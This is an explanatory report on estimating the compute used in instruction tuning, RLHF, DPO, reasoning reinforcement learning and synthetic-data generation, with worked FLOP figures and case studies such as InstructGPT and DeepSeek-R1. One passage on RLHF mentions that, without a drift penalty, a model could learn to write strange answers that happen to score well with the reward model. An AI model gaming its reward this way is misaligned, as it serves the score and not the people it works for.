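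Released versions of a model may also share some of their tuning. Olmo 3's Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning, was first tuned on the reasoning examples because they improved its mathematics and coding. It was then tuned on about 1.7 billion tokens of its own instruction data, which took 647 chip-hours for the 32-billion-parameter model. Counting only this last step would miss about 97 per cent of the chip-hours used in the model's instruction tuning. JetBrains, by contrast, tuned its two versions separately, so neither total should include the other's run.

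Developers also use instruction data outside the instruction-tuning stage. JetBrains added instruction examples to the second phase of pre-training, and the Olmo 3 developers deliberately included instruction and reasoning data in mid-training. This lowers instruction tuning's reported share of compute without reducing total compute.

Developers have little reason to keep better records for this stage alone. Erben and colleagues suggest exempting activities from detailed tracking if together they use less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asks for details. For the example model, a tenfold underestimate of instruction-tuning compute would change the total by 0.6 per cent, far less than the usual uncertainty in pre-training compute.

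## Preference training: several models in one training step

Instruction tuning runs one model, so 6ND covers nearly all of its compute, but preference training can run four models on the same text. A developer who applied 6ND to the main model alone could miss two-thirds of the compute in this stage. This mistake has usually had little effect on total training compute because preference training uses few tokens.

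### One step of RLHF

Most early RLHF used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that updates a model in many small steps. *ReaL* (2024), a paper on speeding up RLHF, breaks each round of PPO into six operations on four models.

The main model first writes an answer to a request. It processes the request in one forward pass, then runs another for each token it writes. The reward model, which the developer has already trained on people's choices, processes the request and answer together and gives the answer a single score.

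The reference model limits how far the main model can drift. It is a frozen copy of the main model from before RLHF, and it calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the answer. The training program then reduces the reward if the main model has moved away from those probabilities:

reward = score − β × (log p_main − log p_ref)

Here p_main and p_ref are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the main model could learn to write strange answers that happen to score well.

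The value model estimates, at each token, how much reward the answer will receive. PPO needs these estimates because the score applies to the whole answer, while the program has to adjust the probability of each token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how the program assigns the score to the last token, gives earlier tokens only their share of the drift penalty, and combines these rewards with the value model's estimates. Roughly, the program makes a token more likely if the expected reward rises after it, and less likely if the expected reward falls.

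At the end of the round, the program trains the main model on its own answer and trains the value model to make better estimates. For the main model, PPO removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent. The reward and reference models stay frozen.

### Adding up the cost per token

If all four models have N parameters, each forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token and each update takes 6N:

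| Operation | Model | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Write the answer | Main model | 2N |
| Score the answer | Reward model | 2N |
| Measure drift | Reference model | 2N |
| Learn from the answer | Main model | 6N |
| Estimate the reward and learn from the error | Value model | 6N |
| Total | | 18N |

The total is three times the cost of ordinary training. For the example model, it is 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP per token.

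The figure of 18N assumes that the value model's estimates come from the same forward pass that begins its update. *ReaL* lists these as two separate operations, which raises the total to 20N. Many programs also run the main model over the finished answer again before the update to record the probability it gave each token, which brings the total to 22N. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a paper on more efficient reinforcement learning, counts 16N for a PPO step without generation. Adding 2N for generating the answer also gives 18N, but this total includes both of the extra passes above and leaves out the reward and reference models. A developer who reports "18N" should therefore list the operations it includes.

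The assumption that all four models are the same size matters more. If the reward model has R parameters, the value model has V, and the program trains on each answer K times, the compute is

C = D × (4N + 2R + K × (6N + 6V))

D includes the tokens of both the request and the answer. If the models are all the same size and K = 1, the compute is 18N per token. Training on each answer four times would raise it to 54N. Developers often reduce the compute by using small auxiliary models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used a value model of only 8 billion parameters to train a 405-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Reasoning RL often needs neither a reward model nor a value model. Without them, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* puts the compute at 10N per token.

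Other simplifications have smaller effects. The formula leaves out attention, as 6ND does. It also treats the models as identical in design, although their outputs differ. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a reward model produces one number per answer and a value model one number per token, while the main model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a large model, the layer that calculates these probabilities is a small part of the total. The formula also leaves out the compute used earlier to train the reward model.

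Measured times support the count for the updates, but not for generation. In the PPO runs timed in *Unlocking the Critic*, updating the main model took 160 seconds per step and updating the value model took 151, which fits their equal cost of 6N. Their separate forward passes took 43 and 38 seconds. These four operations account for 392 of the 582 seconds in a step, which leaves about 190 for generation and everything else. Generation probably took most of that time, about a third of the step, although it is only a ninth of the 18N. Chips generate text inefficiently because the model has to produce each token before it can start on the next. A hardware-based estimate that applied the utilisation of the updates to the whole step would therefore overstate the compute.

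### InstructGPT

OpenAI was one of the few developers to publish compute for RLHF separately, in its paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Share of pre-training |
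|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pre-training | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100% |
| Instruction tuning | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.13% |
| RLHF | 60 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 1.6% |

RLHF took about 12 times as much compute as instruction tuning, but most of that compute probably went to training on pre-training text. Early versions of the model had become worse at some standard language tests, so OpenAI mixed in text from GPT-3's pre-training data. It used eight pre-training examples for each of the 256,000 answers the model wrote. If each example filled the model's limit of about 2,000 tokens, training on them at 6N FLOP per token took about 50 petaflop/s-days.

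The formula above gives the remaining compute, which went to PPO. OpenAI used reward and value models of only 6 billion parameters, partly to save compute, and trained on each answer once. This brings the compute per token to about 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP, or 10.3N instead of 18N. At 2,000 tokens for each request and answer, PPO would take about 11 petaflop/s-days. The two parts add up to 61 petaflop/s-days, close to the published 60. The match may be partly luck, since many answers were presumably shorter than the limit, but it suggests that learning from preferences used about a sixth of the compute recorded as RLHF.

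The pre-training text could also explain why an outside estimate was so much lower than OpenAI's figures. Davidson and colleagues put all of InstructGPT's fine-tuning at about 0.31 per cent of pre-training compute, whereas OpenAI's two figures add up to 1.8 per cent, or about 0.4 per cent without the pre-training text.

Adding OpenAI's two figures doesn't give the exact total for the final model, because they belong to different models. The instruction-tuned model went through its examples 16 times, but OpenAI started RLHF from another version, which it had tuned for only two passes with some pre-training text mixed in. The total should include the two-pass run instead of the 16-pass run.

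The effect on users was large for so little compute. Human raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3.

### DPO: preference training without the loop

DPO removes the reward model, the value model and the need to write new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference model. For any reward, the model that best meets this goal gives each answer a probability proportional to

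p_ref × exp(reward / β)

They then turned this relation around. If a model is the best one for some reward, that reward can be calculated from the model's own probabilities:

reward = β × log(p_main / p_ref) + a constant for each request

The constant would be extremely hard to calculate, because it depends on every possible answer to the request. But RLHF usually assumes that people's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same request, so the constant cancels. This leaves an error that the training program can calculate directly from a pair of answers:

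error = −log σ(β × log(p_main / p_ref) for the preferred answer − β × log(p_main / p_ref) for the rejected answer)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Training makes the largest changes for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly.

The main model needs a forward and a backward pass on both answers, at 6N per token, and the reference model needs a forward pass, at 2N. DPO therefore takes 8N per token:

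C = 8 × N × D

D has to include both answers in each pair, and the request twice, because the model normally processes the request once with each answer. A developer who counted only the preferred answers would miss about half the compute.

The reference model never changes, so the program can calculate its probabilities once and store them. Lambert and colleagues did this to save memory. Storing the probabilities doesn't change total compute if training makes one pass over the data, since the reference model still has to process every token. With three passes, it reduces compute from 24N to 20N per token in the dataset. A developer who logged only the main training run would miss the compute used to calculate these probabilities.

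Suppose the example model is trained by DPO on a million pairs, and each request with one of its answers averages 500 tokens. Then D = 2 × 500 × 10^6 = 10^9, and training takes 8 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01 per cent of pre-training compute. PPO on the same number of tokens would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02 per cent. To reach 1 per cent, PPO would have to process 50 billion tokens.

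The difference in running time can be much larger than the ratio of 18 to 8. Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO using the same requests. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many machine-hours. Slow generation probably explains part of the gap, and the PPO run may also have processed more tokens. PPO's average scores were slightly lower, but the researchers had not tuned it carefully and thought more work could improve it. They chose DPO for preference training largely because it needed less compute.

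### The case of Tülu 3 405B

Erben and colleagues estimate the compute of DPO for Tülu 3 405B, which started from Llama 3.1 405B. They assume that this stage processed 150 million tokens:

8 × 1.5 × 10^8 × 4.05 × 10^11 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is almost five orders of magnitude below the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B.

The estimate of 150 million tokens looks low. Lambert and colleagues list 354,192 preference pairs across their data mixes. If the largest model used about that many, 150 million tokens would average only about 210 for each request with its answer. The developers cut off texts at 2,048 tokens and trained on the data once, which sets an upper limit of about 1.5 billion tokens and 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is still only about 0.01 per cent of pre-training, so the conclusion holds even if the estimate is nearly ten times too low.

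A hardware-based estimate could be further off. DPO on the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 took 19 hours on 64 H100s, which would be 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. But the model trained on 334,302 pairs, and 8ND would give only 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP even if every text had reached the maximum length. Utilisation was therefore below 18 per cent, and probably well below, since most texts were probably shorter than the maximum. Typical utilisation figures from pre-training don't apply to short runs like this one.

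Erben and colleagues call the benefit of DPO marginal, citing a rise in the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. These scores don't match those of the 405B model, whose average rose from 77.5 after instruction tuning to 79.6 after DPO, according to Lambert and colleagues. The lower scores probably come from an experiment on the 8B version that compared different kinds of preference data.

The average gain is small on either set of figures, but some individual scores changed more. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judges chat answers against those of a fixed rival, the 405B model's score rose from 30.4 to 49.8. Its score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 on a set of difficult mathematics problems and from 87.7 to 85.5 on safety. Because methods like DPO can greatly improve particular abilities with very little compute, Erben and colleagues would let a regulator ask for figures even on stages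 exempt from detailed tracking.

### Which computation belongs to the model

The 8N figure covers only the last part of the work. To make the preference data, Lambert and colleagues collected requests and had four models answer each one. The models came from a pool of outside models and, for some requests, included the instruction-tuned Tülu model. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

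Erben and colleagues list the outputs of this process and ask whether each could help train a different model. They would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs specific to that model. They would exclude computation whose results other developers could reuse, just as nobody counts the work of making a standard dataset.

| Product | Reusable for other models | Counted |
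|---|---|---|
| Requests | Yes | No |
| Answers from outside models and the model itself | Yes | No |
| Ratings of the answers | Yes | No |
| Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Yes | No |
| Reference model's probabilities for each pair | No | Yes, 2N per token |
| Main model's probabilities for each pair, and the update based on them | No | Yes, 6N per token |

Preference training also uses the outside models and the reference model. The reference model is the main model as it was after instruction tuning, so its training compute is already in the total and shouldn't be counted again.

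Erben and colleagues count the compute used to calculate the reference model's probabilities, which clearly falls under the rule because the probabilities are useless for a model with a different starting point. It counts even though the program can calculate them days before training and doing so doesn't update any parameters.

Answers that the model writes itself are harder to classify. Erben and colleagues treat them as reusable, and another developer could train on them. But Lambert and colleagues included them because, in their experiments, this particular model did better with data that included its own answers than with data from other models alone. In PPO, generating answers clearly counts toward training compute, because each answer depends on the model's current state and the program trains on it straight away. A developer could therefore reduce its reported compute by having the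 model write its answers in advance and storing them as a dataset.

Some methods fall between the two. In online DPO, which Lambert and colleagues tried and dropped because it brought little or no improvement, the current model writes two answers, a reward model chooses between them, and the current model is then updated with DPO. If all the models are the same size, 12N per token would count: 2N for writing, 2N for scoring, 2N for the reference model and 6N for training. If the developer instead collected answers from the latest model once a week and then ran ordinary DPO, only 8N would count. Meta's six rounds of post-training for Llama 3, each with new data, were closer to the weekly version. The rule doesn't specify how often a model must write new answers before generating them counts as part of its training.

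## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: a growing share after pre-training

Preference training takes little compute because it processes few tokens. Reasoning RL has no such limit because the model generates the text it learns from. It is the main reason pre-training's share of total compute is falling. Architecture-based and hardware-based estimates differ more for this stage than for any other. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-documented model, reasoning RL could have used anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 20 per cent as much compute as pre-training.

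### A model that writes its own training text

Reasoning RL needs only tasks and a way to check the results, unlike pre-training and instruction tuning, which need existing text or answers. The model can attempt a hundred-token mathematics problem any number of times, writing thousands of tokens in each attempt. The developer can also reuse the problem later, because the model will have changed and will write something different.

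*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the training settings for R1-Zero, the first model in the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 project. Each training step used 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each of 32 questions, for a total of 512. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to 5.3 million rollouts from about 208,000 different questions. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and twice that in the last 2,200 steps. The model had no human reasoning to imitate, yet its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its rollouts also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches, which increased the compute per question.

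Developers can increase compute without adding tasks. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 53,000 mathematics problems and scaled up by going through them more times. But with the usual training method, a task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails.

That method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

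advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

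A fixed set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. The scarce input is now difficult tasks whose results a program can check, rather than text. For a later model, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments (simulated settings in which a model can act) and 85,000 prompts, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

### What a rollout costs

GRPO needs no value model, because the group's average reward takes the place of the value model's estimates, and no reward model if a program checks the answers. Three of PPO's operations remain:

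| Operation | FLOP per token |
|---|---|
| Generate the rollout | 2N |
| Run the reference model to measure drift | 2N |
| Train on the rollout | 6N |
| Total | 10N |

Suppose the developer of the example model collects 100,000 tasks and the model attempts each one 500 times over the whole run, averaging 20,000 tokens per attempt. The model then generates 10^12 tokens, although the tasks may contain only about 10 million. The compute is 10 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP, which is 11 per cent of the pre-training compute for only 7 per cent as many tokens.

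Of the 10^24 FLOP used for reinforcement learning, the passes that update the model's parameters take 6 × 10^23, and generation and the reference model take 2 × 10^23 each. Counting all of it brings the example model's total to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while counting only the updates gives about 9.6 × 10^24.

Some developers leave out the reference model, which reduces the compute to 8N. Khatri and colleagues did so, in line with several earlier reports on large training runs. DeepSeek found that a weak drift penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. Attention adds compute because rollouts are long. For a model of width 10,000, it adds up to 17 per cent on texts of 20,000 tokens. It adds much more in DeepSeek's models, whose attention design saves memory but requires extra arithmetic during generation. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts generation for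 that design at 4N per token instead of 2N at an average length of 4,000 tokens.

### AlphaGo Zero: 540 times more compute to generate than to train

In the 10N sum, generation takes a third as much compute as training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used far more compute for generation than for training. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate one move and 10^11 to train on it.

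The difference came from search. For each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network picked out promising moves. Monte Carlo tree search then ran the network repeatedly to explore many possible continuations and arrived at a better choice. Training adjusted the network towards that choice, so the next search started from better moves. The training passes alone made up about 0.2 per cent of the compute. The rule that Erben and colleagues propose also counts the search, because the positions and moves depended on the network's state at the time.

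If the example model's reasoning RL had the same ratio, its 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training would come with 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP of generation, 36 times its pre-training compute. Language models are still far from this ratio, but some methods move closer to it. *DeepSearch* (2025) applies Monte Carlo tree search to reasoning RL for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which improved faster with search than with additional ordinary training. Discarding rollouts also raises the ratio. If a developer generated 100 rollouts for each one used in training, generation would take about 33 times as much compute as training.

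### Why the two estimation methods drift apart

A more general formula covers discarded rollouts and repeated training:

C = N × D × (2 + f × (2 + 6K))

D is the number of tokens generated, f is the share that the developer keeps, and K is the number of times the program trains on each one. It assumes that the developer discards rollouts before running the reference model. For the example model and 10^12 generated tokens, it gives:

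| Case | FLOP per generated token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Train on every rollout once | 10N | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Discard half of the rollouts | 6N | 6 × 10^23 |
| Discard three-quarters | 4N | 4 × 10^23 |
| Train on every rollout four times | 28N | 2.8 × 10^24 |

Architecture-based estimates are too low if they are calculated from the number of training steps and the batch size, because these leave out discarded rollouts. If three-quarters of the rollouts were discarded, the estimate would include only 2.5 × 10^11 tokens. At 10N per token, that gives 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^23. Such filtering is common. Khatri and colleagues dropped groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, and they stopped generating attempts at problems that the model had nearly mastered.

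Training for DeepSeek's later models also masks some failed rollouts, which removes them from the comparison of rewards, when the model has changed too much since it generated them. Masking saves less compute than discarding because the program must first run the current model over a rollout to measure the change. If the drift penalty is in use, the masked rollout still contributes to it and goes through the backward pass.

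The number of updates is easy to mistake for K. R1-Zero generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, and the program split them into 16 batches and made one update with each. Each rollout went through training only once, so K is 1. Setting K to 16 would give an estimate of 100N per token, which is ten times too high.

When a model searches the web or runs a program, the results add tokens to its context that it must process like its own text. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training in which models with up to 7 billion parameters planned trips, using as many as 60 tool calls per rollout. To calculate rewards, the training setup used a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to convert each plan into a standard form. That model uses about 37 billion parameters per token, or about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it processed. This is slightly more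 than the 10N FLOP per token that a 7-billion-parameter model needs for generation, reference and training together. An estimate based only on the trained model's N would leave out the compute used to convert the plans.

The tools often run on ordinary processors, whose work neither method counts. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Cursor, an American maker of AI coding tools, as saying that its training required hundreds of thousands of simultaneous sandboxes (isolated computers in which a model can edit and run code). While a model waits for a tool, its AI chips may be idle, which adds chip-hours but no FLOP.

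Low utilisation is the biggest problem for hardware-based estimates. As in PPO, generation uses chips inefficiently, and the longest rollouts can hold up the rest of a batch. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. Their appendix gives a lower range of 1 to 10 per cent for reinforcement learning. The two reinforcement learning ranges together span 1 to 20 per cent, so FLOP estimates for the same number of chip-hours could differ twentyfold.

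At 10 per cent utilisation, the example model's 10^24 FLOP of reasoning RL would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 12 days, compared with 26 days for pre-training. The stage would take 11 per cent as much compute as pre-training but 44 per cent as much chip time. An outsider who applied the pre-training utilisation of 40 per cent to those 12 days would estimate 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the true figure.

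A single utilisation figure may not describe even one run. Khatri and colleagues generated rollouts on some chips and trained the model on others, so utilisation has to be measured separately for each group. It also depends on scheduling. They compared a common setup, which generates a large batch and then trains on it, with one in which the generating chips keep generating rollouts and receive new parameters after every update. The second setup reduced idle time, so the model reached the same performance in fewer chip-hours.

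### Early figures and DeepSeek-R1

When lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute, according to an article that Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. DeepSeek's V3 model was at the upper end of this range or above it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for adapting the model to longer texts and only 5,000 for post-training, about 0.2 per cent of the total. But V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of R1 models, and training R1 took far longer than 5,000 chip-hours, so the post-training figure can't include it.

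OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in 2024 without publishing a figure for its training compute. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers estimate in their joint article that o1's reasoning training took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. They call this a best guess and aren't certain that o1 was based on GPT-4o.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, gave outsiders much more information. That month, Ege Erdil estimated its reinforcement learning compute in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. The first version of DeepSeek's paper indicated about 8,000 training steps and an average rollout of about 4,000 tokens, but not the number of rollouts per step. Erdil assumed 1,024 questions per step with 64 attempts each, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, which gave about 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This was nearly 20 per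 cent of the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pre-train V3. Erdil named the assumed batch size as the largest source of uncertainty.

The guess was far too high. The current version of the paper gives 512 rollouts per step, not 65,536. Even with the longer run of 10,400 steps, R1-Zero generated only about a hundredth as many rollouts as the estimate assumed. At 4,000 tokens each and 10N per token, the run took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of pre-training. If the average was 10,000 tokens, it took 2 × 10^22, or 0.6 per cent. Even if every rollout had reached the maximum length, the figure would be 2.4 per cent before adding attention.

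DeepSeek also reported that R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That is 3.8 per cent of V3's pre-training hours. At top speed in BF16, the chips could have performed 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The earlier estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 is 1.7 times that maximum, and even in an 8-bit format it would need far higher utilisation than real training runs achieve. The lower estimates of 8 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 imply utilisation of about 2 and 5 per cent, which fits the ranges that Denain and Wu use.

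| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | Basis | Relative to V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 estimate | Guessed batch size | About 20% of FLOP |
| Chip time | Disclosed by DeepSeek | 3.8% of chip-hours |
| Recalculated from the published settings | Average rollout of 4,000 to 10,000 tokens | 0.2 to 0.6% of FLOP |

Erben and colleagues repeated the 20 per cent figure as a possible sign that developers were moving compute to post-training. Developers were doing so, but R1 was weak evidence for how much they were moving.

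The whole R1 project took 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5 per cent of V3's pre-training. Besides R1-Zero, this includes 5,000 hours for creating instruction data and 41,000 for training R1 itself. DeepSeek started R1 from the V3 base model rather than from R1-Zero's parameters. It tuned the base model on a few thousand examples, trained it by reinforcement learning and used the result to write most of a dataset of about 800,000 examples. It then tuned the original base model on that dataset and trained it for a further 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Only these last two stages directly shaped the final model's parameters. They took only part of the 41,000 hours, so counting them alone puts R1's post-training below 1.5 per cent of pre-training by chip time, compared with 5.5 per cent for the whole project.

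### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and disclosed that the model had used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, according to Khatri and colleagues. OpenAI did not give reinforcement learning's share of either model's total compute. Epoch AI, an outside observer, judges in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that reinforcement learning is still a small fraction of total training cost for both models. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025) likewise describes spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pre-training.

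A month later, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) made a much stronger claim, describing reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, with more than ten times as much compute as before. It gives no FLOP figure, so "pretraining scale" could mean equal operations, equal chip time or simply the use of a similar cluster. If xAI meant equal chip time, and utilisation was 10 per cent for reinforcement learning and 30 per cent for pre-training, reinforcement learning used only a third as many FLOP as pre-training.

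*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) gives a more precise figure, a post-training compute budget of more than 10 per cent of pre-training compute. It names too little post-training compute as one reason open models had fallen behind closed ones. If the comparison is with V3's pre-training, the budget was at least 266,000 chip-hours, more than 50 times what V3's post-training had used. DeepSeek first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in six fields, such as mathematics and programming. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. The 10 per cent figure doesn't show how much of the budget went to training them.

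For the same model, the share of compute attributed to post-training depends on what counts as pre-training. Before post-training, DeepSeek trained an existing model on another 944 billion tokens to introduce a more efficient kind of attention. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so this took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6 per cent of V3's original pre-training. DeepSeek calls this continued pre-training, so a comparison with post-training would count it as pre-training, although it came long after the original run.

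Cursor's Composer 1.5 was the first clear case of post-training using more compute than the base model's pre-training. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor started from the same base as its previous model and scaled reinforcement learning to 20 times that model's level. Cursor published no FLOP figure for pre-training or post-training.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model with 32 billion active parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's total compute went to Cursor's own post-training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15 per cent was the training of Kimi K2.5, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot AI. But the 85 per cent includes more than reinforcement learning. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* traces the number to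 a graphic by Cursor that also covers additional training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor also pre-trained the model further on a large dataset of code.

| Model | Compute after pre-training | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models before the EU AI Act | 1 to 10% of the total | Outside estimate |
| o1, 2024 | Under 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.2% of total chip-hours | Developer |
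| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 5.5% of pre-training chip-hours, including R1-Zero | Developer |
| o3, April 2025 | Over ten times o1's reinforcement learning; share unknown | Developer |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | "Pretraining scale", unit unknown | Developer |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Over 10% of pre-training cost | Developer |
| Composer 1.5, before March 2026 | Over 100% of the base model's pre-training | Developer |
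| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85% of the total, including further pre-training | Developer's graphic, reported by others |

The highest shares come from Cursor, which built on other developers' base models. Because it didn't pre-train from scratch and wanted a model for one kind of work, it could put nearly all its compute into later stages. A developer that pre-trains its own large general-purpose model has to divide its chips between pre-training and those later stages.

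### How far the share can grow

In their joint article, Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers put growth in reasoning compute at about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates, a stage that began with a tenth of pre-training's compute would overtake it in about five months. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* plots such a path, assuming more jumps like the one from o1 to o3. This growth can't last, because once reinforcement learning occupies a large part of a developer's chips, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute. Not every developer followed that path, as DeepSeek's figure was just over 10 per cent a year after o1.

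In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the move from pre-training to reinforcement learning and considers the returns on compute poor. Part of his evidence is an OpenAI chart showing that a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score on AIME from about 33 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI replies that the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that better methods can get much more improvement from the same compute. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, their recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, although on far smaller runs than OpenAI's.

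Khatri and colleagues offer better data on this question, from experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. For a fixed model and set of tasks, they found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C grows:

R − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, nine times C_mid brings 90 per cent of the possible gain, and further compute adds little. Some better methods raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. For more compute to remain useful, a developer therefore eventually needs new tasks, a better method or a stronger base model, which usually means more pre-training.

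The curve also makes this stage easier to plan. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. As with pre-training, this predictability could encourage developers to commit more compute to reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the large developers are already concentrating on scaling it.

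None of these figures gives the post-training share of compute for the flagship models of late 2026. Given the disclosures, it is unsafe to assume 1 per cent for them, but the 85 per cent from Composer 2.5 is no better as a default. Even Cursor's share may fall. In mid-2026 it announced that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and this time the total will include its own pre-training.

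## Compute spent on data, auxiliary models and experiments

The stages described so far all update the model's own parameters. Developers also spend compute on generating the model's training data, training other models that teach or grade it, and testing ideas before the final run. At the few companies with usable figures, research and development outside the final training runs costs several times as much as those runs. This compute is also harder to trace, because one dataset or experiment can contribute to many models and may belong to another company.

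### Synthetic data

Erben and colleagues distinguish three uses of compute in training on synthetic data: training the generator, running it to produce the data, and training the new model on that data. Human text requires compute only for the last step.

Suppose the developer of the example model uses another model with 100 billion parameters to generate 3 trillion unpublished tokens, and keeps a tenth of them. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, generating all of them takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6.7 per cent of pre-training compute. Counting only the tokens it kept gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

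| Cost | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the generator, if its pre-training matched the example model's | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing all 3 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 |
| Writing the 300 billion tokens that the developer kept | 6 × 10^22 |
| Training the example model on those 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |

The 300 billion tokens are part of the 15 trillion used in pre-training, so the total of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP already includes the compute for training on them. It doesn't include the other uses of compute. At 10 per cent utilisation, generating the data would take 10,000 H100s about a week.

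Real shares can be higher. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model that relied heavily on synthetic data, Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers put the compute used to generate this data at about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget. They call phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The same share for the example model would be about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The generator was OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, so any estimate depends on a guess about the compute per token. Figures for leading companies are mostly forecasts. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will come to use about 20 per cent of its total compute to generate synthetic data.

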